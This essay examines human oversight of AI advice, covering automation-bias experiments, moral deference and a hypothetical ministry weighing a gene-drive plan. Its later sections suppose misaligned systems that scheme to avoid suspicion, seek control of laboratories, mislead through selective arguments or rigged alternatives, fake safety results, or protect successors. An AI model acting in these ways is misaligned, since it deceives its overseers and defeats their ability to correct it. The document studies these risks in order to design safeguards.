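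How well people did with an AI's help depended on whether they or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI's help were right only 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. If so, people who oversee a system much more capable than they are may be bad at deciding when to accept its advice.

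Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 newer papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error are too wide to say that the shortfall has grown. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also leaves out papers that have not passed peer review, so it probably includes few experiments with the newest models.

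Trials with doctors have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues found in 2026 that AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI help were not clearly better than the AI alone.

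These averages don't justify abolishing the overseer's veto, because its main purpose is to stop rare and very harmful recommendations. Suppose the ministry's staff would wrongly reject 4% of an aligned system's plans and stop 10% of a misaligned system's. With the earlier figures for the gene drive, the wrong rejections lose 0.04 × 80.75, or about 3.2 units, and stopping the bad plans saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. The veto is therefore worth having, even though it makes the staff wrong more often than the system alone would be. It is still too weak to justify the release, whose expected value rises only from −19.25 to about −12.5.

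### How often AI advice misleads experts

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability and AI oversight, cites an experiment with knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked for a torn ligament in 200 scans. They read every scan twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order.

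The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and reduced their mistakes from about 1,020 to 290. In 132 of those 290 cases (45.5%), the clinician had read the scan correctly without the AI and got it wrong after the AI gave a wrong diagnosis. The AI corrected a clinician's mistake 833 times. It was right on about 91% of the scans, so in this experiment the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

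Appropriate reliance was higher when the AI was right. Clinicians then corrected about 97% of the readings they had got wrong alone, but when the AI was wrong, they kept about 76% of the readings they had got right alone. Some of the 132 mistakes may also have been due to chance. In 0.8% of all readings, a clinician changed from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong, so clinicians' answers on difficult scans probably vary from day to day.

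Clinicians without training in sports medicine benefited most, improving from 79.0% to 95.5%, but the AI also misled them most often. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. An overseer therefore can't measure automation bias by asking staff.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which bad advice did much more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

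| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that, after only ten good suggestions, an expert can overlook what they would otherwise have noticed. They don't measure how often a real product misleads radiologists, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made almost a third of the later ones wrong.

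People can also give good advice too little weight. In another experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came largely from the same scan. The experimenters concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

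Laziness explains part of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

### Moral advice

People may resist AI advice most strongly on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants. People trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as harming a few people to help many. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often than with a human in future.

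But people who say they distrust an AI may still follow its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked participants about everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

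In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that they thought came from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher more reliable, and more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. Yet the advice influenced their answers about equally, whichever source they thought it came from.

In the next experiment, 490 people first put their own questions to a system called AdviceAI. Half of them got a version that the researchers had told to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People who got the useless advice rated the system as much less trustworthy than the others did. But when AdviceAI then gave sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, there was no significant difference in how much it influenced the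 two groups.

The last experiment tested whether people respond to the reasons an AI gives. After 663 people had answered a dilemma, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option. Some participants got plausible reasons, some got only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma, and others got absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, while the absurd reasons made them about 7 points more altruistic.

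Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between giving plausible reasons and giving none. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, unless something is obviously wrong. Going by the averages, plausible reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation, so reasons may have a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect. The plausible reasons were also mostly things people could work out for themselves, such as that an extra $100 would be useful, so reasons with new information might have more effect.

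The Kent studies and these experiments are consistent because they measure different things. Myers and Everett asked people how much they trusted an adviser. Landes and colleagues also measured how far advice changed people's answers, and their first experiment found lower trust and equal influence in the same participants. Distrust probably matters more when people choose whether to consult an AI at all. Once they have a reasonable-looking answer, accepting it is easier than working out their own. The dilemmas were also minor and hypothetical, and people might think harder about a decision as serious as wiping out a species.

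So the ministry should not assume that staff who are sceptical of AI will review its advice carefully. An official who says in a survey that nobody should take moral advice from a machine may still approve a machine's recommendation on the value of a species. Whether [deferring on such questions](#) is ever justified is a separate issue.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's gives an overseer something to compare it with, but it doesn't prevent automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Time pressure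 did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Every expert in that analysis gave an estimate first, so it can't show whether they would have made more mistakes without doing so. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

An overseer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can later see which decisions the AI changed, and whether for better or worse. But this takes time. In the knee experiment, clinicians took 14.0 seconds per scan without the AI and 9.4 seconds with it, so requiring them to reach their own diagnosis first would lose the time saved. The ministry's staff can't reach their own conclusion about the mosquito's ecosystem, but before they read the AI's case, they can write down how likely they think the ecosystem is to recover and what evidence would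 change their minds.

### Showing how sure the AI is

If an AI displays its confidence, people could in principle follow it when its confidence is high and think for themselves when it is low. In the knee experiment, clinicians saw a confidence figure and a coloured warning with each diagnosis. The researchers had also shown them examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. But the AI misled them most often when it showed a confidence of only 25%. In the 2024 analysis, displaying confidence made no significant difference on average.

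The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect on average. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when its advice came with explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. *AI Consilium* mentions an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites research in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

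Hiding the least reliable advice may work better than labelling it. The knee researchers estimated the effect of hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans, where it was more likely to mislead than to help. Misled readings would have fallen from 132 to 77 and corrected readings only from 833 to 806, reducing total mistakes from 290 to 265. The researchers calculated this from the original readings, and nobody repeated the experiment. Choosing which advice to hide also requires data on where the AI tends to mislead people, which nobody has for a decision as unusual as the gene drive.

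### Inserting cases that are known to be wrong

A hospital can also mix a few deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones and see how many its doctors catch. If they catch 15 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. If the doctors have also caught 30 real errors, there were probably about 40 in total, and about ten got through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

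Dratsch and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can measure automation bias, but there is little evidence on whether using them regularly would make overseers of AI more careful. The method takes reviewers' time, and somebody has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, much as AI systems learn to recognise tests. Their catch rate for clumsy errors would then be a poor guide to whether they would catch a harmful plan that a misaligned system had designed to look reasonable.

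### Auditing what people accept

Organisations have a reason to investigate when somebody overrules an expensive AI system. But if they review only rejections, they can find algorithm aversion but not automation bias. The selective doctor from the earlier example rejected 50 good recommendations and 50 bad ones, so an audit of the rejections would find that half were mistakes, and the hospital might tell the doctor to trust the AI more. Yet 50 of the 900 recommendations the doctor accepted were also bad. If the hospital audited a random 100 acceptances, it would expect to find five or six of them.

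Such an audit requires 100 careful reviews, and it works only if somebody can establish the right answer, at least afterwards. When nobody can check the advice, auditors can only judge whether the overseer looked at the evidence. An organisation could also remove a source of bias that is easier to fix. If staff must write a justification to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, they have a reason to accept. Requiring the same effort for both would remove that incentive, though it would slow down every routine approval.

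### When there is too much to review

All of these remedies take time, and AI can produce recommendations faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, each programmer was submitting about 1.8 times as many changes to the company's software. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review rather than by getting people to review faster.

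By those figures, a team that used to make 100 changes a month would have reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. If the team now makes 180 changes a month, it would review about 122 and leave about 58 unreviewed. The reviewers would be doing more work than before, but about five times as many changes would go unreviewed.

The company had replaced many of its reviewers with AI, and the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that it adopts, stayed about the same. This does not show that review was as good as before, because the rate could also stay the same if the changes got worse and the reviewers became more lenient.

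Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, rose by a factor of 1.4, a smaller increase than in the total number of changes. That is mildly reassuring, since a lot of obviously broken code would probably have led to more reverts. But the count of reverts misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as undiscovered security holes, and any that programmers fixed with a new change instead. To find out whether the 58 unreviewed changes were safe, the company would have to have people carefully examine a random sample of them.

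The people who did review AI-written changes don't seem to have approved them automatically. Those changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to adoption, though they were also larger.

It is less clear whether people generally review AI's work less often than other people's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 332 active software projects and found that the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI changes. The gap was not consistent when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it. The researchers counted a change as reviewed if one person other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks, however briefly.

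When reviewers can't examine everything, the organisation should decide what they skip. A hospital could have doctors check every recommendation for surgery and only a random sample of appointment reminders. Otherwise the doctors will probably skip whatever arrives on the busiest day.

### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to decide on job applications or credit. As Bauer explains, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with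 enough authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, credit, education and the courts. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system that recommended a gene drive would not obviously belong to any of these categories.

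Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person placed between it and the decision can't actually overturn its output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the power to change the outcome and enough understanding to recognise when that is necessary. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

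Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a regulator can't easily tell whether an overseer has this ability. It can check that a company has appointed and trained somebody, but the result looks the same whether that person examined the AI's work or just agreed with it. He also argues that the ability decays when the system is rarely wrong. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an overseer handles 20 cases a day, the overseer will see about one error every ten weeks and get little practice at spotting them.

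Bauer cites the knee experiment as a failure of the alertness that Article 14 demands. That is only partly fair, because the clinicians made far fewer mistakes with the AI than without it. But the AI still misled them 132 times, even though they had been trained and warned, saw a confidence figure with every diagnosis, and were completely free to disagree. A company that wanted to show that its overseers could use their right to override the AI would need to report how many wrong recommendations they catch, not only that it trained them.

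## What should the overseer do when the recommendation seems wrong?

An overseer who can reject bad advice still has to decide what to do with advice that seems bad but may be good. Suppose the ministry's staff agree with 90 of every 100 recommendations and think the other ten are wrong. If the ministry accepts only the 90, it gains little from a wiser adviser, because most of what the adviser could teach the staff is in the other ten. But if it accepts all 100, it has no safeguard against a misaligned system.

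Advice can be new without seeming wrong. If the system suggests giving cattle a drug that kills the mosquitoes that bite them, the staff may see the point at once even if they had never thought of it. The dilemma arises only when advice still seems wrong after the system has explained it.

### How far strange advice should lower trust

The ministry can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the strange recommendation should lower its confidence that the system is aligned. Before seeing the recommendation, it is 95% sure. Suppose aligned systems give advice this strange 2% of the time and misaligned ones 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 19 of the 950 aligned ones and 10 of the 50 misaligned ones would give such advice. The ministry should therefore now be about 66% sure (19/29) that the system is aligned.

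If aligned systems are much wiser than the staff, they may give strange advice more often. If they do so 10% of the time, the probability that the system is aligned is 95/105, or about 0.90. Both figures are below the ministry's action threshold of 0.959.

| Strange advice from aligned systems | Strange advice from misaligned systems | Probability of alignment, starting from 0.95 | Starting probability needed to reach 0.959 |
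|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.979 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.974 | 0.922 |

Since the ministry starts just below the threshold, strange advice can justify the release only if it makes the ministry more confident that the system is aligned. An aligned system must therefore be at least 1.24 times as likely as a misaligned one to give such advice. This could happen if most misaligned systems were scheming and avoided anything that might arouse suspicion. But if overseers therefore began to trust strange advice more, scheming systems would have less reason to avoid giving it.

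Nobody has measured these rates, but the ministry can often tell which is likely to be higher. Controlling the ministry's laboratories would help the system pursue almost any aim, so a misaligned system is much more likely than an aligned one to recommend that the ministry hand over control. A recommendation to spray houses at noon instead of at dusk gives the system no obvious advantage. If that recommendation seems wrong, the system may have better information about mosquitoes, or it may have made an honest mistake.

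An aligned system can also make honest mistakes. If the strangeness of the gene drive lowered the chance that an aligned system's plan would work from 90% to 70%, the average gain would fall from 85 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and the action threshold would rise to about 0.973.

### Surprising facts and surprising values

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that commentators took for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. In the fourth game, AlphaGo played several more moves that looked like mistakes. These were mistakes, and Lee won. Spectators couldn't reliably tell a brilliant move from a blunder when they saw it, but they could find out by watching the rest of the game.

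People can also learn from such moves. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), a paper on AI moral advisers, mentions research in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play.

The ministry can treat some surprises the same way. If the system predicts that bats will thrive without the mosquito, biologists can remove it from a small area and count the bats. But suppose the system also recommends using gene drives on a dozen harmless insect species, because it has concluded that their lives contain more suffering than pleasure. Scientists can investigate whether insects feel pain. If insects do, people will still disagree about whether that is a reason to eliminate them, and no experiment will show who is right.

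Later approval is not a substitute for winning the game. In fifty years, citizens might be glad that the insects are gone, but their country would have raised them to believe the policy was kind, and they might have been equally glad of the opposite policy.

### Moral deference

Pure moral deference means adopting a moral view only because someone else holds it, rather than because they know some fact that you don't. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why this seems odd when relying on a weather forecaster does not. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and the rest of us should be able to learn from those people by asking. One explanation is that we can check a forecaster's reliability against the next day's weather, but have no similar independent way to check who is reliable about morality. This is a serious problem for the ministry, which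 has no moral track record to judge the system by.

Alison Hills gives a different explanation, using the example of Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out whether the same reasons apply to oysters. Hills thinks understanding why something is wrong matters more than having the right belief about it.

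Critics reply that moral deference is often sensible. Paulina Sliwa points out that people regularly ask friends for moral advice, for example when they know their own interests may be distorting their judgement. A manager deciding whether to dismiss his brother would do well to ask somebody else. Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that always gives the right answer. He accepted that a user could learn what to do from it, but worried that relying on it would leave the user without the feelings and habits of a good person.

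Howell's worry matters less for a ministry than for a private person, since citizens care more about whether the decision is right than about the minister's character. Hills's point still applies, because the minister has to justify the decision to people who may be worse off because of it, and "the system concluded this" doesn't give them a reason they can examine.

### Learning from the adviser's reasons

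An overseer can learn from a moral adviser without deferring to it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish deference from what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers. If he points to the window and she sees the rain, he has only helped her find out for herself.

Inspiration works even if the adviser is unreliable. In another of their examples, Rahij greets Sonja with their usual joke, that she got the statistics wrong in her new paper. She thinks about her draft and realises that she did, so she has learned something true from a joke. In the same way, a misaligned AI could point out that the ministry protects elephants because they suffer but has never asked whether insects do. The staff could see that this is inconsistent without trusting the AI.

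This resolves the ministry's dilemma when the staff can follow the argument, because the advice stops seeming wrong once they understand it. But people can learn by inspiration only what they can see for themselves. If a moral argument is as hard to follow as the ecology, the ministry must either defer to the AI or do without its advice. A misaligned system can also mislead the staff by choosing which true considerations to mention, and AI systems are already very persuasive. The staff should therefore hear the best case against the conclusion from someone else before deciding they have seen its merits for themselves.

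Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer "Socratic" advisers, which question people instead of telling them what to do. They fear that people who only receive verdicts will lose their moral skills, much as people who constantly use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. The ministry would then also lose its ability to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

### Following what one would want if one were wiser

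Some argue that people should accept moral conclusions that seem alien to them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the example of someone about to drink a liquid they don't know is poisoned. They wouldn't want to drink it if they knew, so they have a reason not to drink it now. Likewise, if people would pursue some moral aim after enough reflection, they already have a reason to pursue it.

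History gives the argument some support. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people have already made the moral corrections they minded least, so the ones that remain will tend to be those they most dislike. Good moral advice from a wise AI may therefore often seem wrong.

If that is true, a human veto will block the most valuable advice. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. A beginner who saw Carlsen give away his queen would probably object, and would usually be wrong. But everyone knows that Carlsen wants to win and has won thousands of games. If there were a 5% chance that someone had paid him to lose, and a loss would be a disaster, vetoing the move would be more reasonable. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that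 nobody should hand over important decisions before there is strong evidence of alignment, so the comparison applies to a later stage than the one the ministry is at.

The poison example also depends on knowing what one would want. Someone can test the liquid, but the ministry has only the system's claim that wiser citizens would want to eliminate the insects. Bentham's Bulldog suggests first establishing that an AI is good at philosophy and then asking it whether its conclusion is objectively right. That makes recognising good philosophy very important.

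Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI and philosophy, doubts that AI will be good at philosophy. He argues that people have a history of philosophical progress, while there is no similar evidence for AI, whose abilities seem to lean more towards technology. He would reconsider if such evidence appeared, but he would also want to know that the AI was doing correct philosophy rather than finding whatever persuades people. The recent mathematical results don't provide this evidence, because nothing can check a moral theory the way a computer can check a proof. People report good philosophical discussions with AI, but these are little evidence of what an AI would conclude by itself.

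Dai also considers the possibility that morality is partly or wholly subjective. Two perfectly competent philosophers with different starting values could then reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. He thinks people should follow their own conclusions if an AI's starting values differ from theirs.

Bentham's Bulldog has a partial answer. If there are no objective moral facts, the AI should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of them would want to maximise total happiness, that view would get half the votes in an imaginary parliament. An AI that did this well would be following people's own conclusions. But the ministry would have to trust the AI's prediction of those conclusions, which it could test directly only by having people do the reflecting themselves.

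Dai's argument is stronger for the ministry's decision today, because we don't yet have a good way to verify an AI's moral competence. The argument doesn't justify ignoring moral advice forever, or treating a first reaction as a considered conclusion.

### Whether protest shows that a plan is mistaken

Most people would be horrified if the ministry set out to eliminate a dozen harmless species. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore argues that such a reaction is evidence that the plan is mistaken, and that an intelligent AI would treat it as evidence. He is responding to a story in which programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

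Loosemore says that an AI clever enough to do this would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its programmers make errors and that it often has to stop reasoning early. If almost everyone objected to the drip, the AI would have overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. To go ahead, it would have to act as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't. He thinks an AI with such a contradiction in its design would have made similar blunders all along and could never have become dangerously intelligent.

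The usual reply is that the protest is evidence of what people want, which matters to the AI only if its goal depends on what they want. Suppose its program defines happiness as a high level of dopamine. The AI can agree that the programmers meant something else and still be correct that the drip will raise dopamine. It can accept that it might be wrong about any fact and still have no reason to change its goal. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they still use contraception.

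Yudkowsky objected that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore answers that programmers can easily add code that makes the AI check its plans with them, and asks why it would not have to check with them before the rewiring. A check that covered every action would prevent the rewiring, but someone has to make it cover every action, including ones that nobody has thought of.

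He also blames the story on an outdated picture of AI as a logical program with one explicit goal. He expects intelligent systems to balance many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly worded instruction can dominate. Current language models are more like these systems than like the AI in the story, but they can still learn the wrong aims in training, so an overseer can't count on an AI to drop a plan because people object.

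The ministry can still treat the protest as evidence. But as with persuasion, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people protest against bad plans than good ones, and if a plan is unfamiliar enough, they may protest whether it is good or bad.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a reason to expect such protests. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many of them, including most opponents of slavery, would have been appalled by interracial marriage. He concludes that something about the distant future would horrify people today, no matter how good that future was.

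The ministry should ask protesters for their reasons. Fishermen may object because they know that fish eat the insects' larvae, which the system may have missed and the ministry can check. Others may say only that the plan is disgusting, which is weaker evidence, since people have felt the same about many things that turned out to be harmless. But forcing a policy on most citizens does harm of its own, even if they are wrong about the policy.

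### A judge who can only say no

Yudkowsky's essay proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. If the programmers could see the result before the AI acted on it, they might prevent a catastrophe, but they might also reject a good future because it shocked them. He therefore considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

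The judge could stop the AI but could not adjust the result. If the programmers could adjust the result until they liked it, they would be imposing their own values on everyone else. If all they could do was stop the AI, Yudkowsky thought, humanity would be no worse off than before.

Repeated refusals can let the overseer steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because choosing one of three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, while choosing one of sixteen gives them four bits.

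A ministry has a right to shape its own malaria policy, so it may ask for changes. But if the system is misaligned, each new plan gives the staff another chance to accept a harmful one by mistake. Suppose every plan the system proposes is harmful and the staff recognise 90% of harmful plans. The chance that they accept a harmful plan is 10% if they see only one. If they keep asking until they find a plan they like, the chance rises to about 27% after three plans and 81% after sixteen, assuming their mistakes are independent. The ministry should therefore become more suspicious with each plan it rejects.

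A veto protects against harm that the judge can recognise in time. It would stop the dopamine drip, but not a gene drive that does its damage in the soil, where nobody looks. A veto also doesn't help the judge decide what to do about an outcome that looks terrible but comes with good arguments. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees parents weeping over a policy towards their infants, reads wise philosophical justifications for it, and has to decide whether to switch off the AI.

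*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* discusses using a computed, wiser version of a real person as the judge. The judge's veto could fail because of a programming error, or reckless people could remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the AI, because they thought it was faulty and feared that a rival would launch something worse. If the designers misunderstood what a human mind is, they could build that misunderstanding into both the AI and the judge, so the judge would approve the AI's mistake.

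These problems can affect an ordinary veto too. A minister who learned from the same textbooks as the system's developers may miss what they missed, and a safety committee that rejects everything may soon lose its powers. The post compares the judge to a seat belt, which is useful unless it makes the driver think crashes are harmless.

### Between obeying and refusing

The ministry can ask for an alternative that achieves most of the benefit without the part that seems wrong, instead of carrying out the strange recommendation or ignoring it. Suppose the system proposes a combination of vaccines, nets and drugs that would bring 70% of the drive's average gain of 85, or 59.5 units, and the staff can establish that this plan would do at most 100 units of harm. Even if the probability of alignment has fallen to about 0.655, the plan's expected value is 0.655 × 59.5 − 0.345 × 100, or about 4.5,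 so the ministry can accept it without deciding whether the original recommendation was wise.

The alternative also shows how much benefit the system attributes to the disputed part. If the system estimates that leaving that part out would lose only 5% of the benefit, there is little reason to accept it. A misaligned system could exaggerate the loss, or offer a deliberately poor alternative to make its first plan look better, so the staff should propose alternatives of their own and ask the system what is wrong with them.

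An independent second opinion can restore some of the lost trust. Suppose the ministry gives the malaria problem to a second system without mentioning the first one's answer. If the second system would reach the same conclusion 40% of the time when the first is aligned and 10% of the time when it is misaligned, agreement multiplies the odds that the first is aligned by four. That raises a probability of 0.90 to about 0.974, which is above the threshold, but raises 0.66 only to about 0.88. The increase will be smaller if the systems share training data.

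For a moral recommendation, the ministry should also consult people who start from different moral views. If a utilitarian, a Catholic bishop and a fisherman all accept the case against the insects after hearing both sides, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on one peculiar assumption, though it could still be wrong.

Waiting is useful if the ministry will learn something in the meantime. If the recommendation rests on a surprising factual claim, the ministry could collect another season of data on bats. If it rests on a surprising moral claim, the ministry could see whether the argument still convinces people months later, after critics have attacked it and the system has stopped promoting it. Societies have often needed decades to change their minds on moral questions, so a year may not be enough. The ministry can reasonably wait much longer before eliminating harmless insects than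 before acting on malaria, which kills people every year.

The ministry could also run the island trial. With the earlier figures, the trial gains 8.5 units on average if the system is aligned and loses 50 if it isn't, so it is worth running only if the probability of alignment is above about 0.855. If the strange advice has lowered that probability to 0.90, the trial is still worth about 2.9 units. If it has lowered it to 0.66, the trial would lose about 11.7 units on average, and the ministry should refuse the trial too.

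A pilot would be much less useful for deciding whether to remove the harmless insects. It would show whether the drive could remove them from an island, but the disagreement is about whether removing them is right, and the trial would do on a small scale what the objectors think is wrong.

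## When should an overseer stop deciding case by case?

A ministry can commission trials and second opinions for a gene drive, but not for every recommendation it receives in a week. Joshua Clymer, who proposed in 2025 that safety research be handed over to AI systems, describes a hypothetical researcher whose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. The researcher still has to press "approve" before the company deploys anything. An eight-hour day leaves less than three seconds for each task, so the researcher wouldn't know if the agents were faking safety results. Giving each task even six minutes would take 125 full-time reviewers.

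This researcher already practises standing deference, which means deferring to a system on a whole class of decisions rather than deciding each time whether to defer. An overseer who adopts it deliberately can choose which decisions it covers and when it ends, but the researcher drifted into it, so nobody set those limits.

### Approval in name only

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI could do them serious harm if it tried and they count on it not to. They hand over decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a person still signs off. A programmer who lets an AI write code that could hide security flaws has handed over trust. If the programmer also accepts nearly every design suggestion with a keystroke, the AI is making the decisions too.

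The draft compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. A ministry could apply the same test to itself. If its officials changed only two of the AI's 500 recommendations last year, their opinions had little effect on what happened. That may be because the advice was good, so the ministry should also plant errors in some recommendations and see how many the officials catch.

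An overseer can lose influence even while making every decision. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of a president who always decides personally, but relies on briefings that an AI wrote.

Nominal approval can also be unfair to the person who gives it. A social worker who overrides a child-welfare program may get the blame if a child dies, and one who follows it may get the blame if it discriminates. Agents also work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone looks, according to *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The primer discusses monitoring agents as they work, auditing the results afterwards, and steering the agents.

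### Doing better than the people it would replace

Before an overseer hands over a class of decisions on purpose, it needs some standard for the system to meet. One comes from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

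- the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe
- restrictions prevent it from causing one
- it could cause one but reliably won't
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe

They expect developers to move down this list as AI improves. Arguments that rest on restraining an untrusted system weaken as systems get better at evading restraints. Eventually, AI may be too complex for people to assess without relying on AI advisers.

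Clymer and colleagues count AI advisers as credible if the advisers consistently give their judgements about safety and those judgements are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers. An adviser that can spot a dangerous system but keeps quiet when the system is its own successor would not be credible. So a developer has to show that the advisers are trustworthy before citing their opinion. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances.

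Matching human judgement may also not be enough. Suppose one new system in ten would cause a catastrophe, and human evaluators approve every safe system and 5% of the dangerous ones. About 0.55% of the systems they approve are then dangerous. An AI adviser that approves only 4% of the dangerous ones reduces this to 0.44%, which is still more than four times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention as a possible limit on the risk of catastrophe.

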